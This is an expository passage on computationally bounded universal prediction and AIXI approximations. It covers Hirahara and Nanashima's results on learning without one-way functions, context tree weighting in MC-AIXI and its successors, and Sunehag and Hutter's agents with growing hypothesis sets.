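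The same difficulty arises with better-known problems. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all NP problems would require a much faster method for 3-SAT. P versus NP also remains open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. The refutation did remove the support for many hardness results that assumed the hypothesis. Those problems may still be hard, but any argument that program search must take exponential time now needs another basis.

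### One-way functions

A learner only needs to make good predictions on the data it is likely to see, which is easier than finding the shortest program for every possible string. Whether this is feasible depends on whether one-way functions exist.

A function f is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of inverting it. The algorithm is given f(z) for a random n-bit input z, and it succeeds if it finds any input that f maps to f(z). Its chance of success is negligible if it falls below each inverse power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n², once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

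Almost all of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would show that P differs from NP. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not rule them out, because a function can be one-way even if inverting it takes subexponential time, provided that time is more than polynomial.

If one-way functions exist, they severely limit efficient learning. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. The generator and seed together form a short program for the string, so Solomonoff's predictor makes only about as many mistakes on it as that program has bits. A polynomial-time learner predicts the next bit hardly better than chance, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the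 string from coin tosses.

### Universal extrapolation

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin also argued the converse in 1990, that if one-way functions do not exist, a computer can efficiently carry out a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prediction. They called the method universal extrapolation but gave no details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, gave a full proof and worked out what it implies for other kinds of learning.

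The method starts from the time-bounded universal distribution Q^t. A sample from Q^t is the string a universal machine prints within t steps when it runs a program r made of t random bits. A fraction 2^−ℓ of all t-bit strings begin with a given ℓ-bit program, so shorter programs get more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. Unlike the speed prior, Q^t has a fixed time limit.

Prediction then takes three steps:

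1. Define a function f that takes a random string r and a number i, runs r for t steps, and returns the first i symbols of the output.
2. If no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can invert f on typical outputs. A stronger form of inversion is also possible, in which the algorithm picks almost evenly among all the strings r that would have produced the output.
3. Give this algorithm the observed data as if they were an output of f. Run the r that it returns and read off the next symbol.

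In effect, step 2 draws a hypothesis at random from those that fit the data, with the right weights, and never goes through the list.

The inversion may fail on a small share of outputs, which limits the guarantee. A source with an s-bit description has a weight of about 2^−s in Q^t, so failures could be up to about 2^s times as common in data from that source as they are under Q^t. The designer can compensate by lowering the failure rate when s is small, but this takes too much computation when the source contains a long secret. If an efficient process chooses the secret at random, however, the process as a whole has a short description, so extrapolation works for most of the secrets it could choose, which complexity theorists call an average-case guarantee.

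The failures can also be described more intuitively in terms of computational depth. The depth of a string x is −log₂ Q^t(x) minus K(x). It is large when x has a short description but almost every short program that prints x takes longer than t steps. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient random process has at most about a t/2^k chance of producing a string with depth above k. A learner whose data come from an efficient source will therefore rarely encounter deep strings, though they exist.

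### Learning in Pessiland

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which complexity conjectures are true. In the one he called Pessiland, NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. It seemed to combine the drawbacks of the other worlds, with neither fast algorithms for typical NP problems nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima, however, call it "a wonderland for machine learning".

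Their main theorem concerns sources with a hidden state that changes over time. For example, Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages, updating their private notes as they go. Eve sees only the messages and tries to predict Bob's next message well enough to impersonate him. An efficient random process chooses the initial s-bit secret, and Alice and Bob's programs also run in polynomial time.

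By the theorem, an efficient learner for all such sources exists if and only if there are no infinitely-often one-way functions, which are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily all. The learner observes on the order of s/(ε²δ) messages. With probability at least 1 − δ, its predicted probabilities at a randomly chosen point in the exchange are within distance ε of the true ones.

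For a secret of 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 100,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum proved a similar result in 2006, but their bound gives about 100 million messages for the same case, and their learner had to be given Alice and Bob's programs in advance. The new learner needs only limits on quantities such as the running time and the size of the secret.

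Several other forms of learning are feasible under exactly the same condition. One is agnostic learning, in which a learner must label examples nearly as well as the best rule in some class, even if no rule in the class is perfect. The guarantee for each form holds on average over sources.

A learner in Pessiland can predict well without producing a hypothesis of any particular form. An earlier learner, by Avrim Blum and colleagues, had to output a rule from the same class as the true one. In the more general setting that Hirahara and Nanashima consider, this requirement can make learning as hard as solving NP problems on average, which is infeasible in Pessiland. They therefore let the learner predict with any program. So a computer in Pessiland could predict data well and still be unable to find the simple law behind the data.

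### An efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's theorem

Solomonoff's error bound holds for every computable source, not just for most. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove an efficient version for every source with limited running time, but their proof requires a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions.

They assume that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate how compressible any string is. For every string x of n bits and every time limit t, the estimate must, with high probability, lie between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). (In complexity-theoretic notation, GapK^t-vs-K is in pr-BPP.) The algorithm doesn't have to find a short program for x. Such an algorithm exists if NP is easy on average, that is, if every NP problem has a randomised algorithm that is fast on average when an efficient process generates the instances.

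Under this assumption, one polynomial-time learner works for every randomised program of s bits that generates m symbols within t steps, where each symbol can be a string of n bits. If m is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), then at a random point in the sequence the learner's predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ. Solomonoff's bound requires the same amount of data for this accuracy, up to a constant factor. The learner's running time does not include the factor of 2^s that makes Levin search impractical.

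The learner divides the past into an earlier part and a recent part. It predicts how the recent part will continue, using a universal distribution over programs that can consult the earlier part without penalty. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that this division lets the learner avoid deep strings, on which average-case methods can fail.

Polynomial time can still be far too long. The bound on running time is a polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), so it grows rapidly as the learner is required to predict well in more of the rounds. If the source runs for a million steps, t^(1/δ) is 10^12 when the learner may fail in half the rounds and 10^60 when it may fail in only a tenth of them.

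The same method can choose actions that minimise expected loss, which brings it closer to AIXI. However, the loss in each round depends only on the current action and outcome, and the action doesn't affect later data. The method is therefore not enough for an agent whose actions change its environment.

| If this is true | What efficient universal prediction can achieve |
|---|---|
| P = NP | Works for every efficient source |
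| NP is easy on average but P ≠ NP | Works for every efficient source, by the 2025 theorem |
| NP is hard on average, no one-way functions exist | Works for most efficient sources, by the 2023 theorem |
| One-way functions exist | Fails on some efficient sources, even on average |

Nobody knows which row describes our world, but anyone who relies on encryption implicitly assumes it is the last. Even if it is, efficient learning fails only for some sources, such as pseudorandom generators with secret seeds. A learner can still do well on data from simpler processes, but it cannot have a guarantee that covers every efficient source.

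### The password game

The obstacle discussed so far is computing time. An agent can also learn slowly because its environment provides too little information, in which case a faster computer does not help.

Suppose the environment has a secret password of n bits. In each round, the agent enters n bits and gets a reward of 1 if they match the password and 0 if they don't. The rules take a fixed number of bits to write down, so the description of the whole environment is longer than the password by only that number. If the rules take 60 bits and the password 40, the environment is one of the 100-bit hypotheses of the running example.

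A wrong entry rules out one password and reveals nothing about the others. If all passwords are equally likely, the chance of success within k different attempts is k/2^n, and finding the right one takes about 2^n/2 attempts on average. For 40 bits, that is about 550 billion attempts, or more than 17,000 years at one per second. An agent that could evaluate every program instantly would need just as many attempts, because the difficulty in this game is in testing the hypotheses, not listing them.

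This does not contradict Solomonoff's error bound. A predictor that always expects a reward of 0 is wrong only when the agent enters the right password, so it predicts almost perfectly while the agent earns nothing. The bound concerns predictions about the history that occurs, and a history of failed attempts contains very little information about the password. The first failed attempt at a 40-bit password provides about 1.3 × 10^−12 bits.

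Searching for a hypothesis can be compared to finding the 40-bit seed of a pseudorandom generator from its output. Each bit of output typically halves the number of seeds that fit, so a little more than 40 bits are usually enough to determine the seed. Finding it then takes only computation, about 18 minutes at a billion seeds a second. With a much longer seed, the search becomes infeasible, even though enough output would still determine the seed.

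| | Pseudorandom generator, n-bit seed | Password game, n-bit password |
|---|---|---|
| Observations needed | slightly more than n bits of output | about 2^n attempts |
| Effect of unlimited computing power | finds the seed from those observations | none |
| What would help | an efficient way to invert the generator | more informative feedback |

Suppose that, after each attempt, the password game revealed how many bits were correct before the first error. Each failure would then settle at least one more bit, and the agent would find a 40-bit password within 41 attempts. If the game instead gave no such feedback and locked permanently after three wrong entries, the agent's chance of success would be 3/2^40, about one in 370 billion.

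A different prior would not solve the problem either. Solomonoff's prior favours simple passwords, such as 40 zeros, but most passwords have no description much shorter than themselves. Any prior that makes some passwords more likely, including the speed prior or a frugal universal prior, makes others less likely. Therefore, no agent can be guaranteed to quickly learn to act well in every environment with a short description.

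## MC-AIXI, an agent that mixes over a restricted class of models

An agent that does not have to cope with every environment can use a class of hypotheses that is easy to compute with. MC-AIXI, the first AIXI-like agent practical enough to run on an ordinary computer, does this. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, first posted in 2009 and published in a journal in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a set of simple decision trees, and AIXI's exhaustive planning with random sampling. MC-AIXI solved only small problems and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a computer can weigh an extremely large class of hypotheses exactly, without searching through them, if the class has the right structure.

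### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the last few bits, and the number of bits it looks at can vary. For example, a tree might contain these three rules:

- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3.
- If the last two bits were both 0, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5.

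Each rule is a leaf of the tree, and the recent bits that lead to it are its context. In a tree of depth D, a context is at most D bits long.

The number of possible tree shapes grows extremely fast with D. A tree can either stop at the root and use one probability for everything, or split on the last bit and have a smaller tree, of depth at most D − 1, on each side. If N(D) is the number of trees of depth at most D, then N(D) = 1 + N(D − 1)². Since N(0) = 1, the formula gives 2, 5 and 26 trees for depths of at most 1, 2 and 3, and 458,330 for depths of at most 5.

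### Context tree weighting

In 1995 Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting, a data compression method that computes the exact mixture over all these trees. It uses a single full tree of depth D in which every node, not just every leaf, represents a context. Each node counts how often a 0 has followed its context and how often a 1 has.

The first step is to turn the counts into probabilities. After a zeros and b ones, a node predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability

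(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. It starts at one half and moves toward the observed frequency. The product of a node's successive predictions is K, the probability the node assigns to all the bits that have followed its context.

The second step combines the nodes, starting at the bottom. At depth D, a node's weighted probability W is simply K. At every other node,

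W = ½ K + ½ W₀ W₁,

where W₀ and W₁ belong to the two nodes below it. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split further. The value of W at the root is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the sequence. To predict the next bit, the algorithm calculates how W at the root would change if that bit were a 1.

Suppose that D is 1 and the sequence, after an initial 0, continues 10101010. The root's counts are four zeros and four ones, so its K is about 0.00107. But only ones have followed a 0 and only zeros have followed a 1, so each of the two lower nodes has a K of about 0.273. Their product, 0.0748, is 70 times the root's K. The two trees began with equal weight, but after these eight bits the tree that splits has 98.6% of the total weight. The mixture now gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 1.

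### Why such a large sum is cheap

For D = 2, the formula at the root becomes

W = ½ K + ½ (½ K₀ + ½ K₀₀K₀₁)(½ K₁ + ½ K₁₀K₁₁),

where the subscripts give the context, most recent bit first. Multiplying out the brackets produces five terms, one for each of the five trees. The tree that stops at the root has a weight of ½ and each of the others has ⅛. These weights are a small-scale version of Solomonoff's prior. One can describe a tree by writing one bit at each node above depth D to record whether the tree stops or splits there, and a description of n bits gives the tree a weight of 2^−n.

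The algorithm never multiplies out the brackets. A new bit changes the counts only at the D + 1 nodes on the path from the root to the current context, so the algorithm updates just those nodes.

| Maximum depth D | Trees in the mixture | Nodes in the full tree | Nodes updated per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 63 | 6 |
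| 32 | a number with about 760 million digits | 8.6 billion | 33 |

Even the full tree need not fit in memory, because the program can create each node when its context first occurs.

This saving is possible because the trees share parts. The probability a tree assigns to the data is a product with one factor for each leaf, and a leaf contributes the same factor to every tree that contains it. The prior is also a product, with one factor for each decision to stop or split. The distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), therefore lets the algorithm calculate each shared factor once. General programs lack this structure. Two 100-bit programs that differ in a single bit may perform completely different computations, so running one gives no information about the other.

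The method also works with other node weights. *bacontrees* (2026), a software package for the R language, lets users choose the weights and exactly reproduces the probabilities of context tree weighting as a special case.

The mixture also loses little accuracy by not knowing the right tree in advance. Suppose a tree with four leaves generates 10,000 bits. A bound from the 1995 paper limits the mixture's total log loss to at most about 34 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the tree and its probabilities from the start. About 7 of these bits are for the shape of the tree and 27 are for estimating the four probabilities.

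### From a predictor to an agent

MC-AIXI encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits. It uses the action bits as context but doesn't predict them. Each bit position in the observation and reward has its own context tree, so counts for different positions never mix. The time it takes to update the trees each cycle doesn't grow with the number of past cycles.

For planning, Veness and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which had already succeeded in computer Go. Before each action, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures by drawing percepts from its mixture, and averages the rewards that follow each action. The simulations favor actions that have done well so far but occasionally try the others. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that exhaustive planning would give.

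If the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, the total squared error of the agent's predictions grows only logarithmically with time, provided D is large enough. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in such environments if no mistake is permanent, though they acknowledge the argument is not completely rigorous.

AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward overall. In the tests, MC-AIXI planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, too few to include many of the later rewards from exploring. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions at a rate that fell over time.

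### Results on small problems and Pac-Man

The agent reached optimal or nearly optimal performance on eight small problems. The table shows the resources it needed on an eight-core workstation and the average reward it then earned.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
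| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards. Against an opponent that plays perfectly, the best possible average reward is 1/18 per round. The agent started without being given the rules and took five million cycles to reach that average. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random, and the agent learned to exploit this pattern.

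Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and it matched or beat both on every problem. They also tried a simpler planner that rated each possible first action by averaging over random futures. The simpler planner made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where the agent has to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors while sitting down, then stand up and open the other door. The average reward there fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the remaining problems, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

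Partially observable Pac-Man is far larger, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze without a map. It can detect adjacent walls, see ghosts and food in a straight line of sight, smell nearby food, and tell whether a power pill is active. It earns 10 points for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for getting caught.

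The journal version of *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* plots the results for up to 250,000 cycles, with 500 to 5,000 simulations per move. The average reward per cycle, on a scale from −4 to 2, rose with both experience and the number of simulations. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

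### Cheaper decisions

MC-AIXI uses much of its computing time for planning. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2021; first presented in 2012) describes a way to avoid this. Its agent keeps only the best tree instead of the whole mixture, and uses the leaves of that tree as the states of a simple decision problem. The agent can solve this problem with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. On six problems, including a version of Pac-Man, the agent found policies as good as MC-AIXI's in about a tenth of the time.

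*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that does not model its environment. AIQI uses Bayesian mixtures to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted total. Kim and Lee prove that its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible if its hypotheses include the true distribution of those rewards. This condition is demanding because the rewards depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the hypotheses must in effect cover the agent itself.

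Kim and Lee compared a practical version of their agent, which uses context tree weighting, with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each experiment eight times. Their agent earned more reward for the same computing time on all three. They stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000 cycles, compared with 100,000 for their agent, to keep running times manageable. They note that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing.

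### What suffix trees cannot express

No agent that relies on suffix trees of bounded depth can learn to predict the sequence 11011100101…, which joins the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A short program can print this sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor makes only a finite total error on it. But in the long run, all strings of any given length appear in the sequence equally often, so 0 and 1 follow each context of D bits equally often, whatever D is. The counts at every node therefore approach an even split, and the mixture's predictions approach a probability of one half for each bit. Its guarantee relative to the best tree in the class doesn't help, because no tree in the class does better than chance on this sequence in the long run.

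More ordinary problems also need a longer memory than the trees provide. In the Pac-Man experiment, D was 96 bits and each cycle took 26 (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so the agent predicted from fewer than four cycles of history. This may explain its erratic movements in empty corridors, where the last few cycles look much alike.

Other patterns fit into a suffix tree but need an impractical number of leaves. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and its reward depends on whether it chose 1 an even number of times in its last 20 actions. A program for this rule needs only a counter, but a suffix tree needs 2^20 leaves, about a million, one for each sequence of 20 actions. The agent must learn the reward at each leaf separately. For similar reasons, Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or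 sound.

### Trees that test logical features

As a remedy, Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the recent bits in the trees with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. In the example with 20 actions, a tree that uses the predicate "did the agent choose 1 an even number of times in its last 20 actions?" needs two leaves instead of a million. The recursion works as before, so an agent with D predicates can still mix over a doubly exponential number of trees in time proportional to D.

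*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) presents such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its predicates are written in higher-order logic, which can describe complicated features of a history. Because a long list of predicates would make the trees too deep, the agent first selects the ones that help predict rewards. It repeatedly takes a small random sample of predicates and removes those it can drop without changing which situations make a given reward unusually likely. It then keeps the predicates that remain most often across the samples.

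The main experiment was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, built from email records. Each person was susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, so there were more than 10^680 combinations of infection status alone. The agent saw only incomplete and unreliable test results. At each step it could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine a group of people chosen by how central they were in the network. It lost points for infections and interventions, and earned 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

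Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 1,489 predicates, such as whether the observed infection rate in part of the network exceeded some value. The agent drew 500 random samples of eight predicates to test. When vaccines were weak, it learned to quarantine people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were stronger, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only occasionally. U-Tree and another tree-based learner, PARSS, had the same predicates but did not improve in the comparison runs. The choice of predicates was crucial, as the agent's performance declined during training when a standard random forest method selected them instead.

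With strong vaccines, the agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice had no further benefit. None of the 1,489 predicates contained enough information to express this, so more data would not have helped. The mixture could weigh every tree the predicates allowed, but people decided which predicates to write. A predicate could in principle give the next bit of the counting sequence, but its writer would have had to find the hypothesis before the agent could use it.

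### Adding models during the run

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent to which a person can add new models while it is running. The agent mixes over several models. Each model is itself a mixture over trees and has its own predicates. A model loses weight when it predicts rewards badly. When memory is full, a new model replaces an old one.

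It is hard to decide how much weight to give a new model because it has no record of predictions. The agent treats it as if it had always predicted exactly as well as the mixture. If the mixture's total log loss so far is L (in natural-log units), the new model starts with a weight of e^−L, the same as an old model with that loss. If it instead inherited the weight of the model it replaces, it could start with far too little. For example, if the replaced model's loss were 20 units higher than the mixture's, the new model would start with only about two billionths of the weight it gets under the agent's rule.

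Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's total squared error in estimating future reward, compared with a sequence of models that may switch to a new model when it arrives. The bound grows in proportion to the number of switches and the logarithm of the number of models supplied, so adding a few useless models raises it only slightly.

In the experiments, a program played the part of the human expert. It supplied a new model every 4,000 steps, trained on the previous 4,000. Only 5% of the first model's predicates came from a list of informative ones, and this share rose by 5 percentage points with each new model. Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds:

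- **Taxi and epidemic control.** The agent made little progress until useful models arrived, then far outperformed U-Tree and PARSS. It also improved faster than a version in which new models inherited old weights. In one epidemic run, the largest weight moved to a newly arrived model twice between steps 40,000 and 60,000.
- **Rock-paper-scissors.** The agent eventually played optimally but was less stable than U-Tree, probably because each new model took weight from the others. Only two predicates matter in this game, and U-Tree found them quickly.

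*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same design for settings with several agents. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the design places a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert, and they suggest generating some of the predicates automatically. Theorists have also studied agents that add hypotheses to their own set over time, without a person supplying them.

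## Agents whose set of hypotheses grows over time

DynamicHedgeAIXI relies on someone else to supply new models. *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that would generate its own. At any moment, the agent holds only a few explicit hypotheses. It drops those that experience contradicts and draws new ones from a random process that favours simple hypotheses that are likely to be true. The agent never assigns an explicit probability to a hypothesis it has not yet generated. Instead, the random process implicitly represents its beliefs about such hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter offer this as a model of science and human thought as well as a design for artificial agents.

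### Laws and the rule for suggesting them

The agent describes the world at each step by a list of features, such as its location, the time and the reward it has just received. A law predicts some of the next features from the history and the agent's action. Laws are deterministic, so one failed prediction refutes a law. Correlations between features give probabilities for the features that the laws don't predict. For example, one law might predict that walking to the office kitchen puts the agent at the coffee machine, and another that it will still be Friday evening when it arrives. A correlation then gives the probability of a crowd at the coffee machine on a Friday evening.

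The probability that the process suggests a law is

P(suggested) = 2^−K(law | earlier laws) × P(law is true | history).

The first factor is the probability that the process considers the law. K(law | earlier laws) is a conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the law given all previously suggested laws.

Suppose the agent's only law so far is that pulling a lever turns a lamp red, and that this law takes 40 bits to write from scratch. A variant in which the lamp turns green might take only 10 bits, because a program can copy the first law and change one word. The process then generates the variant with probability 2^−10, about one in a thousand, instead of 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

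The probability that the process suggests the variant also depends on the agent's history. If the agent has pulled the lever and the lamp turned red, the variant is false and the process will not suggest it. If the lamp turned green, the original law is false, and the variant might have an even chance of being true. In that case, the process suggests it with probability 2^−11, or one in 2,048, per draw. For an unrelated 40-bit law that is just as likely to be true, the probability of being suggested is 2^−41, about a billion times smaller.

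Earlier laws can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to generate a new law but never greatly increase it, since a program can ignore them. They help only if the true law resembles something the process has already generated. In the 100-bit example, the process would generate the true hypothesis about once in 2^100 draws. If earlier laws supplied 80 of the bits, it would do so about once in a million draws.

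### Following the rule in practice

No program can calculate either factor exactly, because K is uncomputable. A process can draw laws with roughly the right probabilities by feeding random bits to a universal machine that can read the earlier laws, but some of the resulting programs never halt, and any time limit changes the probabilities.

The probability that a law is true is harder still. Sunehag and Hutter point to probability distributions over logical sentences, including Gaifman and Snir's, for this factor. These probabilities are even further from computable than AIXI when the language includes arithmetic.

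A crude substitute would be to accept any law consistent with the history, which amounts to running random programs and filtering the results. Without helpful earlier laws, this would be no faster than enumeration. Learned proposals, discussed later, are meant to reduce the expected number of draws.

Sunehag and Hutter call their rule an ideal and expect practical processes to depart from it. They mention two existing ways to generate hypotheses: evolutionary algorithms and inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit examples. They did not build or test a practical process themselves. They also assume that the agent already has good features and knows the correlations between them, which they admit is unrealistic. When a law fails, a real learner may need to revise the concepts in it instead of dropping the law.

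### Acting on the most optimistic hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter's agent may hold unrefuted laws that make conflicting predictions. It combines compatible laws into complete environments and picks the environment in which the best plan would earn the most reward. It follows that plan until a prediction fails, then drops the laws that the failure refutes and picks again. A Bayesian agent would instead average over the possibilities.

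Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between a Bayesian agent and an optimistic one with six positions in a row. The agent starts at the first, where the reward is 0 per step. The next four positions each give −1. The last gives +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Suppose that each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the reward one step earlier. Walking to the last position and staying there is worth about 3.1 if it gives +1. If it gives −1, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. A Bayesian agent that considers both environments equally likely expects to lose 1.5 by going, so it stays at the start forever and never learns which environment it is in. The optimistic agent goes. It loses about 6.1 once if the last position gives −1, but if the position gives +1, it keeps collecting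 rewards that the Bayesian agent never gets.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that optimism works in the long run for a fixed, finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent acts on the most favourable environment left in the set. Each failed prediction removes at least one environment, so failures must eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. Since the true environment was also available to choose, these rewards are at least as high as the best plan would earn in the true environment. The chosen environment may still be false, for example about what would happen after actions the agent never takes.

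The same argument limits the number of errors. Count a step as an error if the agent's policy is worth at least ε less than the best available one. Errors can happen only shortly before a failed prediction, because an agent whose predictions keep coming true collects nearly all the reward it expected. With a discount factor of γ, "shortly" means within

ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 46. The total number of errors is at most 46 times the number of failures.

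Laws greatly reduce the number of possible failures. Suppose the world has 30 features, each permanently 0 or 1. There are 2^30 such environments, about a billion, but 60 laws can describe them all, one for each value of each feature. A failed prediction refutes a law and removes every environment that contains it. Only the 30 false laws can be refuted, so there can be at most 30 failures. The bound on errors falls from about 49 billion to about 1,400.

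The password game has no such shortcut, because each password needs its own law about the reward, so the number of laws still doubles with each bit added to the password.

These bounds also do not account for some disasters. If one of two actions leads to maximum reward forever and the other to none, and the agent cannot tell which is which, no method can guarantee a good choice. After the wrong choice, the agent makes no further errors because every policy is then equally bad. Sunehag and Hutter suggest first ruling out any action that would be disastrous in some remaining environment, but here that would rule out both actions.

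### How fast to add hypotheses

An agent whose set of hypotheses grows over time may act badly until the true hypothesis enters the set. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent that cares only about its immediate reward makes at most n + C errors up to time t. The term n is the number of steps at which the agent's hypotheses disagreed about the reward for its chosen action, and C is the number of steps before the true hypothesis entered the set. Once the true hypothesis is in the set, each disagreement refutes at least one false hypothesis, so the number of hypotheses introduced limits the number of later errors.

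The agent controls n with a budget N(t), which grows without limit. It adds a hypothesis only while both the number of disagreements and the number of hypotheses introduced are within the budget. If N(t) grows more slowly than t, the proportion of steps with errors falls to zero.

A tight budget keeps later errors rare but delays the entry of the true hypothesis. With N(t) = √t, the thousandth hypothesis cannot enter before about step 1,000,000. With N(t) = t/10, it could enter around step 10,000, but the bound would then allow errors on a tenth of all steps forever. The agent cannot switch to a tighter budget when the true hypothesis enters, because it generally cannot recognise that hypothesis as true.

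The theorem takes hypotheses in order from a fixed list and does not use the suggestion rule. If the list contains all programs from shortest to longest, about 2^100 others may come before a 100-bit program. Under the √t budget, that program would enter after about 2^200 steps, or 10^60 steps. The theorem allows this because it requires only that C be finite. Drawing hypotheses at random has the same weakness. The true law will almost surely appear eventually if its probability per draw stays above some positive value, but this may take 10^30 draws.

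Probabilistic hypotheses are harder to handle because data rarely refute them outright. If the set is fixed and finite, the agent can drop any hypothesis that gives the data a probability below a chosen fraction of the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives. Sunehag and Hutter do not prove that the proportion of errors falls to zero for growing sets of probabilistic hypotheses.

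### Unconceived alternatives and old evidence

The philosopher Kyle Stanford asked in 2006 whether science is irrational if scientists believe a theory because they cannot conceive of an alternative. On the strict Bayesian view, Sunehag and Hutter concede, it is, because a rational agent must give some probability to every possibility and scientists consider only a few. They defend a weaker standard of rationality with three conditions:

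- A hypothesis is more likely to appear when the evidence makes it more likely to be true.
- Scientists judge it against the evidence once it has appeared.
- They choose experiments that will eventually refute false hypotheses.

The first condition is the suggestion rule applied to a scientific community. Sunehag and Hutter assume it holds but give no historical evidence for it. Even if it holds, it does little to help someone decide how far to trust a current theory, because a better one may be centuries away. Their optimistic agent also fails the third condition, because it has no reason to test a false law if acting on that law keeps bringing the rewards it expects.

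The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related puzzle in 1980, the problem of old evidence and new theories. LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* gives the example of general relativity, which explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The explanation seems to count in the theory's favour. But a Bayesian who already knows about the irregularity gives it a probability of 1, so updating on it changes nothing.

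The puzzle does not arise for Solomonoff's predictor, which includes every computable theory from the start. For agents that add theories over time, Sunehag and Hutter answer that old evidence acts through the suggestion rule. The known orbit of Mercury makes general relativity more probable given the history, and therefore more likely to be among the few theories that scientists test. This explains why a theory deserves attention, but it does not determine how strongly the old evidence supports the theory, because the agent classifies its explicit laws only as refuted or unrefuted.

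### Open-minded Bayesianism

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed open-minded Bayesianism, in which a learner can add new hypotheses over time. The learner has a list of explicit hypotheses and a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. The catch-all has a positive probability but no definite value. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner separates it from the catch-all, gives it the prior it might have had at the beginning, and recalculates using all the data so far. The relative probabilities of the older hypotheses stay the same.

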